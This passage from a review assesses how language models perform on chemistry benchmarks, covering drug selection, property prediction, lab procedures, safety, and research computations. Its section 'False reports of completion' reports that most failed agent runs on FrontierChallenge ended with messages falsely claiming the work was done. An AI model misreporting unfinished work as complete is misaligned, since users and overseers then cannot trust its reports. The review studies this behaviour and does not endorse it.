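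In the hidden experiments, compound 23 blocked PRMT5 at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly. Compound 23 had to enter the cells to act, so it presumably binds PRMT5 tightly enough to make up for its slower entry. It would be the natural choice for studying the protein in cultured cells, but compound 24 might make a better pill despite its lower potency, for the same reasons as compound B above.

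To choose between compounds, a model has to estimate how much they differ in potency and stability, not just apply the general rule that the two can conflict. A tenfold gain in stability may justify a twofold loss of potency but may not justify a tenfold loss.

#### Inside the 84.5%

The part scores in OpenAI's paper are for GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.2 Astra. Some reports don't distinguish between the two models. For example, *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* (Faisal, 2026) lists the scores only under "Astra". The last column of this table is each part's share of the credit multiplied by the fraction of that part's credit that GPT-6 Astra missed.

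| Part | Share of credit | GPT-6 Astra's score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure | 37.5% | 95.4% | 1.7 |
| Scientific explanation | 35.8% | 91.1% | 3.2 |
| Ranking and selection | 17.5% | 50.4% | 8.7 |
| Numerical prediction | 8.9% | 47.0% | 4.7 |

The losses add up to 18.3 points, slightly more than the 16.7 the model lost overall, probably because the part scores are averaged over the problems differently. Either way, about three quarters of the missing credit is in selection and prediction. Almost half the problems involve choosing which molecule should go forward, but choosing compounds accounts for less than a fifth of the credit. A model that got every structure and explanation right but every choice and number wrong would still score about 73%. If the four parts counted equally, GPT-6 Astra would score 71%.

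The weighting also affects comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 25 points, and about 18 of those points came from assembling molecules correctly. Selection scores for all 11 models in the paper fell between 43.6% and 52.8%, and numerical scores between 37.7% and 47.0%. These differences change the overall score by at most 2.4 points.

GPT-6 Luna, which earned little credit for structures, must therefore have scored at least 43.6% on selection. Either a model can earn much of the selection credit through guessing and simple rules, or the best models are little better than the weakest at identifying which compounds turn out well. Scoring random choices would help distinguish these explanations.

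The numerical scores are less bad than they look. A model would score about 47% if every number it gave was wrong by slightly more than a factor of two, and two laboratories measuring the same compound can easily disagree by that much. Even a careful repeat of the original experiment might score well below 100%.

#### OpenAI's own limits

OpenAI says the models may have seen the source papers and patents during training. If so, they could have made some correct choices by remembering what the team did next. The models also had only one attempt at each answer, without software tools, feedback or new experiments. A chemist working with a model over several rounds might therefore get better results. OpenAI concludes that the scores do not show whether models can discover drugs or improve decisions in the laboratory.

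The paper describes the benchmark as close to its ceiling, but only the structure and explanation scores are. It calls for a harder version, and Faisal reports that OpenAI has proposed one in which models can look things up, run calculations and revise their work. A harder version that kept the current scoring weights could again reward progress in drawing molecules more than progress in choosing them.

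### What a chemist or a dedicated model would score

OpenAI has published no scores for medicinal chemists on these problems, so nobody can say whether 50% is poor or close to what an expert manages from the same evidence. OpenAI accepts in its paper that grading against the published answer may penalise an equally good design, and that independent medicinal chemists need to check the grades. Chemists would probably lose marks for equally good designs too. In ChemBench, chemists agreed only reasonably well with each other on pairs of compounds, so 100% is not a realistic standard for choosing compounds.

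A dedicated property model does not write explanations or assemble molecules from drawings, so it would score only about 26% overall even if its predictions and rankings were perfect. It is more useful to compare the predictions alone, which recent studies have done on other data.

#### Predictions from 60 measurements

The most favourable result for language models comes from Ostarkov, Semakin and colleagues (2026), in *General-purpose foundation models surpass specialized ones on chemical property prediction tasks*. They gave GPT-6 Astra 60 molecules with known values of a property and asked it to predict the values for 40 others. For comparison, they trained 11 specialised chemistry models on the same 60 molecules. They scored the numerical predictions by

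R² = 1 − Σ(measured − predicted)² / Σ(measured − mean)²

which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always answering the average, and negative for anything worse. BACE1, an enzyme studied in Alzheimer's research, had yes-or-no answers, which the team scored on a similar scale.

| Property | GPT-6 Astra | Best specialised chemistry model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal energy | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Energy of the lowest empty orbital | 0.85 | 0.53 |
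| Energy released on entering water | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Solubility in water | 0.92 | −4.66 |
| Preference for oil over water | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Blocking BACE1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the specialised models on all five numerical properties, but those models were a weak comparison. All 11 had learned general patterns from large collections of molecules before this training. *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models For Molecular Representation Learning* (2025) had already found that nearly all models of this kind did no better than a simple fingerprint. In the study by Ostarkov and colleagues, a general program for predicting from small tables, given 43 ordinary molecular descriptors from RDKit, scored 0.86 on the energy of entering water, 0.70 on orbital energy and 0.64 on solubility. GPT-6 Astra still scored higher, but by a smaller margin. Its 0.99 on internal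 energy is less impressive than it looks, because that energy depends almost entirely on how many atoms of each element a molecule has.

Some of the values may also have been in the models' training text, since *ESOL*, the solubility dataset, dates from 2004. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested models without showing them any examples. Predictions from the largest models, from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, had correlations of about 0.85 to 0.90 with ESOL's measured solubilities. For predictions of how strongly compounds prefer oil over water, the correlation was only 0.3 to 0.4.

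Ostarkov and colleagues tested for memorisation by shuffling the 60 known values among the molecules. A model that relied only on these examples should then fail. Claude Opus 5.5 still made good predictions in several tests, which suggests that it had memorised answers, though it may instead have used general knowledge, as a chemist would when ignoring a table that lists sugar as insoluble. Testing the model on compounds that nobody had measured before its training would show which explanation is right.

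The specialised models caught up when they had more data. On orbital energy, the best one with 1,000 known values reached 0.91, against 0.93 for GPT-6 Astra, and another reached 0.97 with 10,000. A language model can't easily use 10,000 values, because the examples and its reasoning have to fit within its length limits.

#### Activity against a particular protein

BACE1 is the only test in the table that resembles choosing a drug, and GPT-6 Astra lost it in all 15 repeats. The repeats used the same 100 molecules, so they are weaker evidence than 15 independent tests would be. The result still makes chemical sense, because solubility and similar properties follow broad trends that a model can learn from textbooks, while activity depends on how a molecule fits one particular binding pocket, where small changes in structure often cause large changes in activity (activity cliffs).

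Guo and Ding also found that small, purpose-built models were hard to beat. They compared four families of methods on 26 properties, from permeability to activity against malaria, with some test sets made up of unfamiliar molecules. Classical methods, such as collections of decision trees that use fingerprints, came first in 47.4% of 156 comparisons. Models that read SMILES strings came first in 28.8%, and those that work on molecular graphs in 21.8%. Rules written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came first in three (1.9%).

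That last figure gives little evidence of what the two language models would predict if asked directly, because they wrote fixed rules about chemical groups and a program applied the rules to each test molecule. *MolRGen* (2026) had open language models make the predictions themselves. Most did no better than random on numerical properties and worse than specialised models on all types of property. The open models are weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the best current language models still need to be tested directly against classical methods on large sets of activity data.

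Specialised programs can also look better than they are. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, describes BALLROOM, a benchmark in which a program has to pick the stronger binder of two compounds whose potencies differ at least tenfold. Three established docking programs, which fit a molecule into a model of the protein, did not significantly beat a rule based on molecular weight alone. Boltz-2, a newer AI model, scored higher, but a program that only looked up the most similar known compounds beat it.

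#### Decisions from laboratory data

In real projects, chemists choose compounds from messy test results as well as from structures. LatchBio's *Benchmarking AI Agents on Small-Molecule Preclinical Pharmacology* gave AI agents preclinical data and asked for decisions with checkable answers. Accuracy was lowest, at 27%, on screening and choosing which early compounds to follow up, and highest, at 55%, on analysing responses to drugs.

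The company's staff read 1,834 failed attempts. Most of the agents had inspected the data and run plausible analyses but still drew the wrong conclusion, sometimes because they misread a test's output and sometimes because they trusted published knowledge over the results they had. Trusting the literature this way could go unnoticed on a benchmark built from published projects, where the literature and the right answer usually agree. It would do the most harm with a new compound that behaves differently from similar published ones.

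## Laboratory procedures, images, safety and research computations

Once chemists have chosen a compound, someone has to write a procedure for making it, carry it out safely, read the instruments and report the result. Most mistakes at these stages don't show up in a reaction equation.

### Written procedures

Making ethyl acetate is a simple example. When acetic acid and ethanol have finished reacting, the flask contains the ester, water, sulfuric acid and leftover starting materials. A student lets the mixture cool, washes it with sodium bicarbonate solution to neutralise the acid, drains off the aqueous layer, adds a drying agent, filters and distils.

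If the student forgets to filter, the drying agent ends up in the distillation flask, where heating releases the water it absorbed. Drying before the wash is pointless, because the wash adds water again. Washing before the mixture has cooled is dangerous, because the wash gives off carbon dioxide, which can throw hot liquid out of the flask. A program that counts atoms would not detect any of these mistakes, because the equation for the reaction still balances.

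*ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such mistakes. It contains 7,306 tasks of six kinds, made from the procedures for 500 reactions and written in a fixed format so that a program can check many of the answers. This table gives an invented example of each kind, using ethyl acetate.

| Task | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
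| Ordering | Pick the right sequence of operations | Wash, dry, filter, distil |
| Step validation | Decide whether an operation makes sense at that point | Filtering before there is any solid |
| Condition validation | Judge a temperature or a time | Distilling far below the ester's boiling point |
| Step completion | Write the missing operation | Filtering, between drying and distilling |
| Contrastive choice | Identify a substance's role | Sulfuric acid as catalyst, not solvent |
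| Explanation | Give the reason for a step | Why the wash contains bicarbonate |

*Can Large Language Models Design Chemical Synthesis?*, by Data Party THU, gives scores for some of the 18 models. GPT-5.2 came first with 70.3 out of 100, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 65.2. Models trained for chemistry, such as ChemDFM and LlaSMol, did worse than the general-purpose ones. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2.

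Step completion was the hardest task, and even GPT-5.2 scored only 51.7 on it. Models can gain marks by guessing in ordering and validation, where they choose between options, but in step completion they have to produce the operation itself in the required format, so some of the lost marks may reflect formatting. Step completion is still the task closest to writing a real protocol, where small error rates add up. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each step right, it would write a faultless seven-step procedure only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

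Some models also picked an option that did not match what they wrote in free text. ChemDIRT found the same kind of instability when it reworded questions. The mismatch matters to a chemist who reads the explanation to decide whether to trust the choice.

Zhang and colleagues also released more than 120,000 training tasks. Data Party THU reports that the small model Gemma-2-9B performed about as well as leading commercial systems after training on them. According to the paper's abstract, however, small models improved but still trailed the strongest systems. The training tasks use the same templates as the test, so part of the improvement may come from learning the format.

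### Apparatus and spectra in pictures

Chemists in the laboratory interpret apparatus, instrument traces and plots as well as text. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2025) introduced MaCBench, which tests models on such images. The team photographed laboratory set-ups, plotted experimental data and took other images from patents. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The table gives the average accuracy on some of the tasks.

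| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Counting the different elements in a picture of a crystal | 85% |
| Matching a hand-drawn molecule to its SMILES string | 80% |
| Identifying laboratory equipment | 77% |
| Finding the highest peak in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 74% |
| Comparing the hazards of two laboratory set-ups | 46% |
| Interpreting NMR and mass spectra | 35% |
| Ranking the peaks in an X-ray diffraction pattern | 28% |
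| Assigning the handedness of a molecule | 24% |

The models could usually name what was in a picture but did much worse when they had to infer something from it. They scored barely above the 22% expected from guessing on questions about handedness. The figure for spectra is less certain than the others because NMR and mass spectra make up only 1.7% of the benchmark. Alampara and colleagues call equipment identification near-perfect, but if the average was 77%, that can be true only of the better models.

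#### The same content as text and as an image

A wrong answer about a spectrum could come from misreading the image or from not knowing the chemistry. To separate the two, Alampara and colleagues gave the models the same information as images and as text, and the models did better with text every time. For X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals from the positions of peaks in a plot, supplying the positions as text improved performance by nearly 35%.

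The gap was only four percentage points when models calculated the volume of a crystal's repeating unit. They needed the lengths of its three edges (a, b, c) and the angles between them (α, β, γ), which the image showed as printed values:

V = abc √(1 − cos²α − cos²β − cos²γ + 2 cosα cosβ cosγ)

The difference between the two results suggests that these models could read numbers printed in an image fairly well but had trouble reading a position off an axis. A chemist using such a model would do better to paste in a table of peaks than a screenshot of the spectrum.

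Newer models still have this problem, at least with drawings of reactions, as Claude Sonnet 5's results on ChemDIRT showed.

#### Several steps, other words and famous crystals

Alampara and colleagues also varied how many steps a question required. Accuracy fell from 74% for finding the highest peak to 28% for ranking peaks, which they interpret as a fundamental limit on linking logical steps. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because one misjudged pair makes a whole ranking wrong and a ranking is harder to guess. With five peaks, a random guess has a one in five chance of identifying the highest but a one in 120 chance of ordering them all correctly.

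Gemini Pro's score on some questions also changed a lot when the team replaced "image" with "diagram" or "plot", or left the word out, partly because some wordings led the model to refuse. Step-by-step instructions helped most of the models with several tasks but did not help Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The models also did better on crystals that appear more often in Google search results, even when they only had to count the elements in the picture. Alampara and colleagues take this as a sign of pattern matching. But well-known crystals are often simple (table salt contains only two elements), so their pictures may also be easier to read.

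#### Laboratory decisions in 2026

*LabOPBench* (2026) tests eight newer models on 756 questions about laboratory decisions, with images and other evidence from the experiment. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 45.8%, GPT-5.5 43.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.9%. Seven of the eight scored lowest on postprocessing, the work after the reaction or measurement, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40.3% there.

These scores can't be compared directly with MaCBench's because the questions are different. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the open-ended answers, including their own, but this doesn't seem to have decided the ranking, since Claude still came first. The models had no software tools, so chemists may get better answers from a model that can use analysis programs.

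### Hazards

The 46% score on MaCBench for comparing two set-ups is low for a task that a laboratory would want done well. LabSafety Bench, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, tests safety in more depth. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules, and 404 laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions. For each scenario, a model must name the hazards and, in a separate test, predict the consequences of particular unsafe actions.

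Unlike a multiple-choice question, a scenario requires the model to identify hazards without a list of options. A multiple-choice question might list four heat sources for distilling ethyl acetate, which catches fire easily, and the model only has to recognise that the open flame is unsafe. A scenario might describe a student distilling ethyl acetate in a closed apparatus while someone at the next bench lights a burner. The model then has to identify both the flammable vapour and the build-up of pressure.

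The best models answered more than 80% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but none scored above 70% on naming hazards. Commercial models did better than open ones on multiple choice and about as well on the scenarios. The developers conclude that no model reaches the safety threshold for reliable use in a laboratory. Even a score slightly above 70% would not be reassuring, because a model that misses three hazards in ten will often overlook one in a scenario with several.

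The same gap limits what an exam can measure. GPT-4 far outscored the volunteers on ChemBench's questions about German law, but a doctoral student who fails those questions may still notice that the apparatus is closed.

Giving a model safety documents to consult may not help. In the LabSafety Bench study, adding retrieved text to the prompt often made safety performance worse, a result that *Contextual Distraction* (2026) highlights but the study's own abstract omits. Extra passages can shift the answer towards the topics they cover and away from the hazard in the scenario. The study tested models older than those of late 2026, which may well score higher on both formats.

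### Calculations and data analysis

*FrontierChallenge* (2026), from the AI developer Apodex, tests whether models can complete research tasks done without lab work, from the input files to the final report. Its 97 tasks cover quantum chemistry (computing the energies and electron arrangements of molecules), molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move), materials characterisation (working out a material's structure and properties from measurements), analytical chemistry, life science and electrochemistry. Twelve models attempted the tasks through programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model run commands and edit files.

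One task concerns a Suzuki coupling monitored by thin-layer chromatography. A chemist puts drops of the reaction mixture on a plate, and a solvent carries the compounds up it at different speeds. For each spot,

Rf = distance travelled by the spot / distance travelled by the solvent

The model gets a photograph of a plate with samples taken at 0, 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, and must determine when to stop the reaction. The starting line and the solvent's final line are deliberately tilted, so the distances must be measured separately in each lane. If a spot is 30 mm above its own starting point and the solvent has travelled 60 mm, the Rf is 0.50. A program that takes the starting line from a lane where it is 4 mm lower gets 34/64, or 0.53, and might assign the spot to the wrong compound. The model must also deliver a working script, five tables, an annotated photograph, plots and a report,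 all consistent with one another.

#### High scores and few finished tasks

A separate grading program checks the files, numbers, figures and code for each task and gives a score out of 100. A task counts as passed only if it scores 99.9 or above. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, each passing 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), although their average scores were 87.9 and 86.6. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 passed 17 each. With one run per task, a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

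A model can have an average score this high and still pass few tasks. If it met each of 12 equally weighted requirements 87.9% of the time, independently, it would average 87.9 points but meet all 12, and so pass, on only 21% of the tasks. The next table gives the highest average score and the highest pass rate in each field, which sometimes belong to different models.

| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate |
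|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

If errors were independent, a model scoring 94.9 points on tasks with 12 requirements each should pass about half of them, but no model in the last row passed any. Either every model missed the same few requirements, or the grading was too strict.

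The grading may explain some of the failures. GPT-5.6 Sol assesses each requirement that calls for judgement three times, and the grader averages the results. If it rejects a five-point item even once, the score falls to 98.3 and the task fails. Shortfalls on judged items appeared in 85% to 97% of failed attempts in materials characterisation, analytical chemistry and electrochemistry, against 43% in quantum chemistry. The paper acknowledges that such differences partly reflect how the tasks are graded. The 60% success rate in quantum chemistry is therefore probably a better guide to what the best models can do than the near-zero rates elsewhere.

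Models also struggled with Terminal-Bench's set of 70 computing tasks from across the sciences. Each model attempted every task three times, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 30.0%.

#### False reports of completion

An unfinished task does less harm if the model admits it is unfinished. *FrontierChallenge* examined how ten models ended their work in 970 Claude Code runs. Of the 849 runs that failed, 641 (75.5%) had a final message that contained language claiming completion. Only 13 had one saying that work was still running or waiting.

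The test for completion language checked for words and phrases, not whether the whole message was honest. A model that wrote "I have completed the report, but one simulation did not converge" could presumably count as claiming completion. Many failed runs had also earned most of the points, so a claim of completion was often nearly true. Such claims are more serious in runs that scored below 50, and 61.2% of those runs ended with completion language.

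Claims of completion also appeared in 109 of the 121 runs that passed (90.1%). Of the 750 runs with such a claim, 109 (14.5%) passed. A user who assumed a 12.5% chance of success without reading the message would have been almost as well informed.

Error messages didn't reliably signal failure either. Of the runs that passed, 94.2% had at least one tool error, compared with 80.7% of those that failed, since a model can hit an error, fix it and carry on. A panel of language models separately reviewed the models' recorded actions and gave each model its lowest mark for checking limits and considering how the work might fail. This may help explain why the models so often claimed success in their final messages, though the study didn't test the link.

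### Results confirmed in the laboratory

Models also struggle to plan experiments from earlier results. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,078 chemistry tasks with 75 software tools. The best overall score was 0.545, and the models did worst at planning syntheses and at *closed-loop optimisation*, in which each round of results determines the next experiments. Even so, one of the clearest laboratory successes of 2026 came from closed-loop optimisation.

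OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with the company Molecule.one on the Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to join carbon to nitrogen. The reaction gives poor yields with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds important for medicines. GPT-5.4 identified this weakness and proposed adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. Maria, Molecule.one's AI system with its own automated laboratory, then ran 10,080 small-scale reactions in two rounds.

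The average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions with a yield above 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials. Eleven pairs gave more product with the additive, and in eight the yield more than doubled. If the additive made no difference, 11 or more improvements out of 14 would occur about 3% of the time.

People did a large part of the work. The division of labor below combines OpenAI's account with that of Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, as quoted in *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026).

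| Work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Writing the prompts for generating and grading proposals | Scientists |
| Proposing the reaction and the additive | GPT-5.4 |
| Choosing four of the top-ranked proposals to test | Chemists |
| Turning the plan into detailed experiments and running them | Maria, with chemists preparing reagents |
| Correcting the experimental plans | Chemists |
| Proposing the second round from the data | GPT-5.4 |
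| Repeating reactions by hand and writing the paper | Chemists |

In the largest correction, the chemists removed the solvent DMSO before the experiment because they feared it would react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. LabSafety Bench tests whether models notice this kind of problem.

The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 can suggest a useful experiment. Maria's experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved the third, so the idea was not a single lucky guess. But OpenAI does not compare the proposals with ones from chemists, who might have done as well if they could also run 10,080 reactions. The average yield of 25% is still low. Four outside experts reviewed the paper, but independent laboratories had not yet repeated the work when OpenAI announced it, and Byrski said there was no plan to release the raw data from the automated experiments.

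*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes a similar project in biochemistry. GPT-5 worked with an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks to make proteins without living cells, and helped lower the cost per gram. In both projects, an instrument could measure the result after every round, so a bad suggestion showed up as a low yield or a high cost, regardless of what the model wrote about it.

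## Why progress in mathematics and coding carries over only in part

Models have helped to settle long-standing conjectures in mathematics, as Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, but the best models still choose between drug compounds little better than much weaker ones do. One possible explanation is that feedback is slower in chemistry. A program can check a mathematical proof in seconds, whereas OpenAI and Molecule.one ran 10,080 reactions to find out how much an additive improves one coupling. Other possible explanations are gaps in the published data, a notation that hides a molecule's shape, the kind of inference chemistry requires, and errors that build up over many steps. The five explanations differ in which abilities they predict should have improved first.

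### Slow feedback

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a common method called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an answer with score r gets the weight

A = (r − mean score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

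The method therefore needs many scored answers. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 5,000 problems, with eight answers per problem on each of 15 passes. That makes about 600,000 scored answers, 60 times the number of reactions in the OpenAI project.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei argues that the easier it is to check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train a model to do it. Wei lists five conditions, which the table applies to three tasks.

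| Condition | Formal proof | Edited molecule | New reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what counts as right | Yes | Yes | Yes, once they set a target yield |
| A check takes seconds | Yes | Yes | No, often hours or days |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only in an automated laboratory |
| The check has little noise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers can be ranked by quality | No, a proof is valid or not | Partly, by similarity | Yes, by yield |

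Noise in experimental results comes partly from the equipment. *Yield Smarter, Not Harder* (Ismail, Landrum and Riniker, 2026) points out that tiny dispensing errors can noticeably change the result of a small-scale reaction. If a laboratory mistakes success for failure, or the reverse, with probability e, the average difference in score between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, or 0.6 when e = 0.2.

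Some chemistry tasks meet Wei's conditions easily. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026) uses RDKit to check whether a molecule is valid, has a drug-likeness score (QED) of at least 0.9, or has a Tanimoto similarity of at least 0.6 to another molecule. But a high QED doesn't guarantee that a molecule will work as a drug, and training rewards only what the program measures.

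Synthesis procedures are harder to score. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) states that rewards based only on the outcome suit them poorly, so it scores each operation instead. The model loses a point for a badly formatted operation and gets none for one of the wrong type. This trains the model to reproduce the procedure a chemist wrote, even if another would give more product.

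If feedback is the main reason that progress carries over only in part, the chemistry skills that a program can check should have improved first. Slow experiments can't be the whole explanation, because chemists have already recorded millions of reactions and measurements. A developer can hide a recorded yield, have the model predict it and score the prediction immediately. Only results that nobody has recorded require a laboratory, so the usefulness of this feedback depends heavily on how good the records are.

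### Gaps in the published record

Chemists mostly publish reactions that worked. Ismail and colleagues compared Buchwald–Hartwig couplings from patents with those from systematic screening experiments. The patent yields were mostly high, while many screening reactions gave little or no product. Records from patents and papers also often omit amounts, conditions and reaction times, and some USPTO-50K questions lack the reagent that determines the product. Many structures appear only as drawings, and large curated collections such as Reaxys and SciFinder require a subscription.

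The records are also repetitive. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes work by Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues on a type of reaction with 75,600 recorded examples, almost 45,000 of which used the same reagent. When a model's training data had the same imbalance, its prediction error rose by about 30%, while a few thousand varied examples lowered the error substantially. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* attributes this repetition to chemists' preference for familiar conditions and reagents they can easily buy. This preference is sensible in the laboratory, but it gives a model few alternatives to compare.

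In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on failed reactions helps. They adapted a model trained on patent reactions to one narrow family of reactions. With 22 successful examples, ordinary training gave 54.9% accuracy. Reinforcement learning that also used 748 failures gave 58.6%, or about six more correct answers on a test of 164 reactions. With 220 successes, ordinary training did better, at 68.5% compared with 63.2% for reinforcement learning.

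Adding failures helped when successes were scarce, but adding successes helped much more. These failures were computer-generated wrong products, which are tidier than real failures. On real screening data with few successes, adding failures raised validation accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4%.

*Scaling Science* (2026) cites a larger benefit in materials synthesis, where a model trained on records that included failures chose conditions that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for human experts. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on failures, because it doesn't include the same model trained without them.

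The scarcity of published failures should make models too optimistic, and most models outside the Claude family were too optimistic about Onepot AI's unpublished reactions. But other disciplines also underreport failures. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a survey of more than 4,600 papers from several disciplines, in which the share reporting positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. In psychology, 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of studies that journals had agreed to publish whatever the result.

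### Notation

Chawla, González-Montiel and colleagues (2026) say in *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* that SMILES and similar notations have a significant limitation because molecules are not one-dimensional. An ordinary SMILES string separates neighbouring atoms, as in aspirin's ring, and leaves out their coordinates. If notation were the main obstacle, models that read structures well should also predict reactions and properties well.

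Ismail and colleagues tested how much information about molecular shape improves yield predictions. They used four sets of screening reactions, described the molecules in five ways, from bare labels to quantum-mechanical calculations, and trained the same kind of simple statistical model on each description. Descriptions of the three-dimensional surroundings of each atom did no better than Morgan fingerprints or simple properties, both of which a program can compute from a SMILES string. Quantum-mechanical descriptions reduced the average error from 4.5 to 3.3 percentage points of yield in one set, made almost no difference in another and did not help in the other two.

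This is evidence that missing information about shape is not the main problem, but the models were not language models, and fingerprints already contain the connections that a language model has to work out. Most of the test reactions also combined molecules that appeared in the training data in other combinations. Even bare labels worked surprisingly well, so the test may not have required much knowledge of structure. Shape may matter more for unfamiliar molecules. On 187 reactions outside the training set, a published model that used quantum-mechanical descriptions predicted some of the high yields correctly, while the fingerprint model never predicted a yield above 50%.

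### Rules and noisy trends

Chawla and colleagues distinguish *deduction*, which they describe as applying known rules to a case, from *induction*, which is generalising from examples. One of their examples concerns chlorine in a mass spectrum. About three quarters of chlorine atoms have mass 35 and a quarter have mass 37, so molecules with two chlorines contain zero, one or two heavy atoms in the proportions

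(3/4)² : 2 × (3/4) × (1/4) : (1/4)² = 9 : 6 : 1

A chemist can use this rule to predict the relative heights of three peaks for a compound that nobody has made. Chemists have no comparable rule for predicting which of two similar catalysts will work in a particular Suzuki coupling. They have to generalise from earlier couplings, whose results also depend on details that nobody wrote down.

The review, which covers research up to October 2025, concludes that language models do best on well-posed problems with clear rules and have mixed results when they must extend trends from little data. It calls working back from a spectrum to a structure "deductive", although several structures may fit the same spectrum. Finding the structure is closer to choosing the best explanation than to applying a rule, so the label also covers some very hard tasks.

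GPT-6 Astra's property predictions partly support the distinction. Given 60 measured compounds, the model predicted solubility well but was worse than a specialised chemistry model at predicting which compounds block the enzyme BACE1. Slow feedback can't easily explain this, since a program can check both kinds of prediction against recorded measurements. Missing examples don't fully explain it either, because the specialised model learned more from the same 60 compounds, although it had already trained on many other molecules. But both tasks require generalising from examples, so induction itself isn't the obstacle, and activity cliffs are a more likely one.

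### Errors over many steps

With independent errors, a model that gets each step right with probability r completes n steps with probability rⁿ.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To complete ten steps correctly 95% of the time, a model needs a reliability of about 99.5% per step. But long proofs and programs have many more than ten steps, so length alone can't explain why chemistry lags. The chance to catch a mistake matters too. Suppose a check finds a share q of the errors, never rejects a correct step, and lets the model retry once. The reliability per step becomes

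r′ = r + (1 − r) × q × r

If each step succeeds with probability r = 0.95, a check that finds every error raises the chance of completing ten steps from 60% to 98%, while one that finds half of them raises it to 77%. A proof checker or a good set of software tests comes close to finding every error. A program that counts atoms in a synthesis procedure is closer to finding half, or worse, because it can't detect a missing filtration.

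Treating errors as independent is a simplification, since a model may get all the later steps right or all of them wrong depending on whether it understood the problem. Still, some evidence fits the pattern. *ScienceArena* (2026) reports that GPT-5 could solve separate parts of a problem on the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad but was less consistent when structure, handedness and numerical checks all had to agree.

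Compounding errors should make models lag only on long tasks, so they can't explain why models did no better than chance in Onepot AI's test, which required a single choice between two catalysts.

### The order in which abilities improved

Between early 2025 and late 2026, models improved most at tasks with exact answers. Counting rings and finding paths through a molecule went from difficult to nearly solved within months. On MedChemBench, GPT-6 Astra earned twice as much credit for molecular structures as GPT-5.6 Sol, while the selection scores of all 11 models in the paper were within ten points of one another.

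This order fits the feedback explanation, since RDKit can score structures but not a choice between untested drugs. It is also evidence against notation being the main remaining obstacle for the strongest models, because reading and assembling structures almost perfectly did not make GPT-6 Astra much better at choosing compounds. Notation is a more plausible cause of the failures in 2024 and early 2025, and of small models' failures today.

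Reaction mechanisms are a useful test case because no program can confirm that a proposed step happens in the flask. The oMeBench score still rose from 29% for GPT-5 to 48% for GPT-5.5, and feedback from experiments is unlikely to have produced that gain. The gain fits better with the distinction between rules and noisy trends, since mechanisms follow rules that textbooks explain at length. General improvement in reasoning or training on textbook mechanisms with known answers could also have produced it.

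The tests may partly explain the different rates of progress, since even an excellent chemist would probably not score 100% on selection. The most likely explanation is that quick checks sped up progress on structures, while choices that depend on small, noisy differences still require measurements that the models don't have or can't generalise from.

### Physics, biology and materials science

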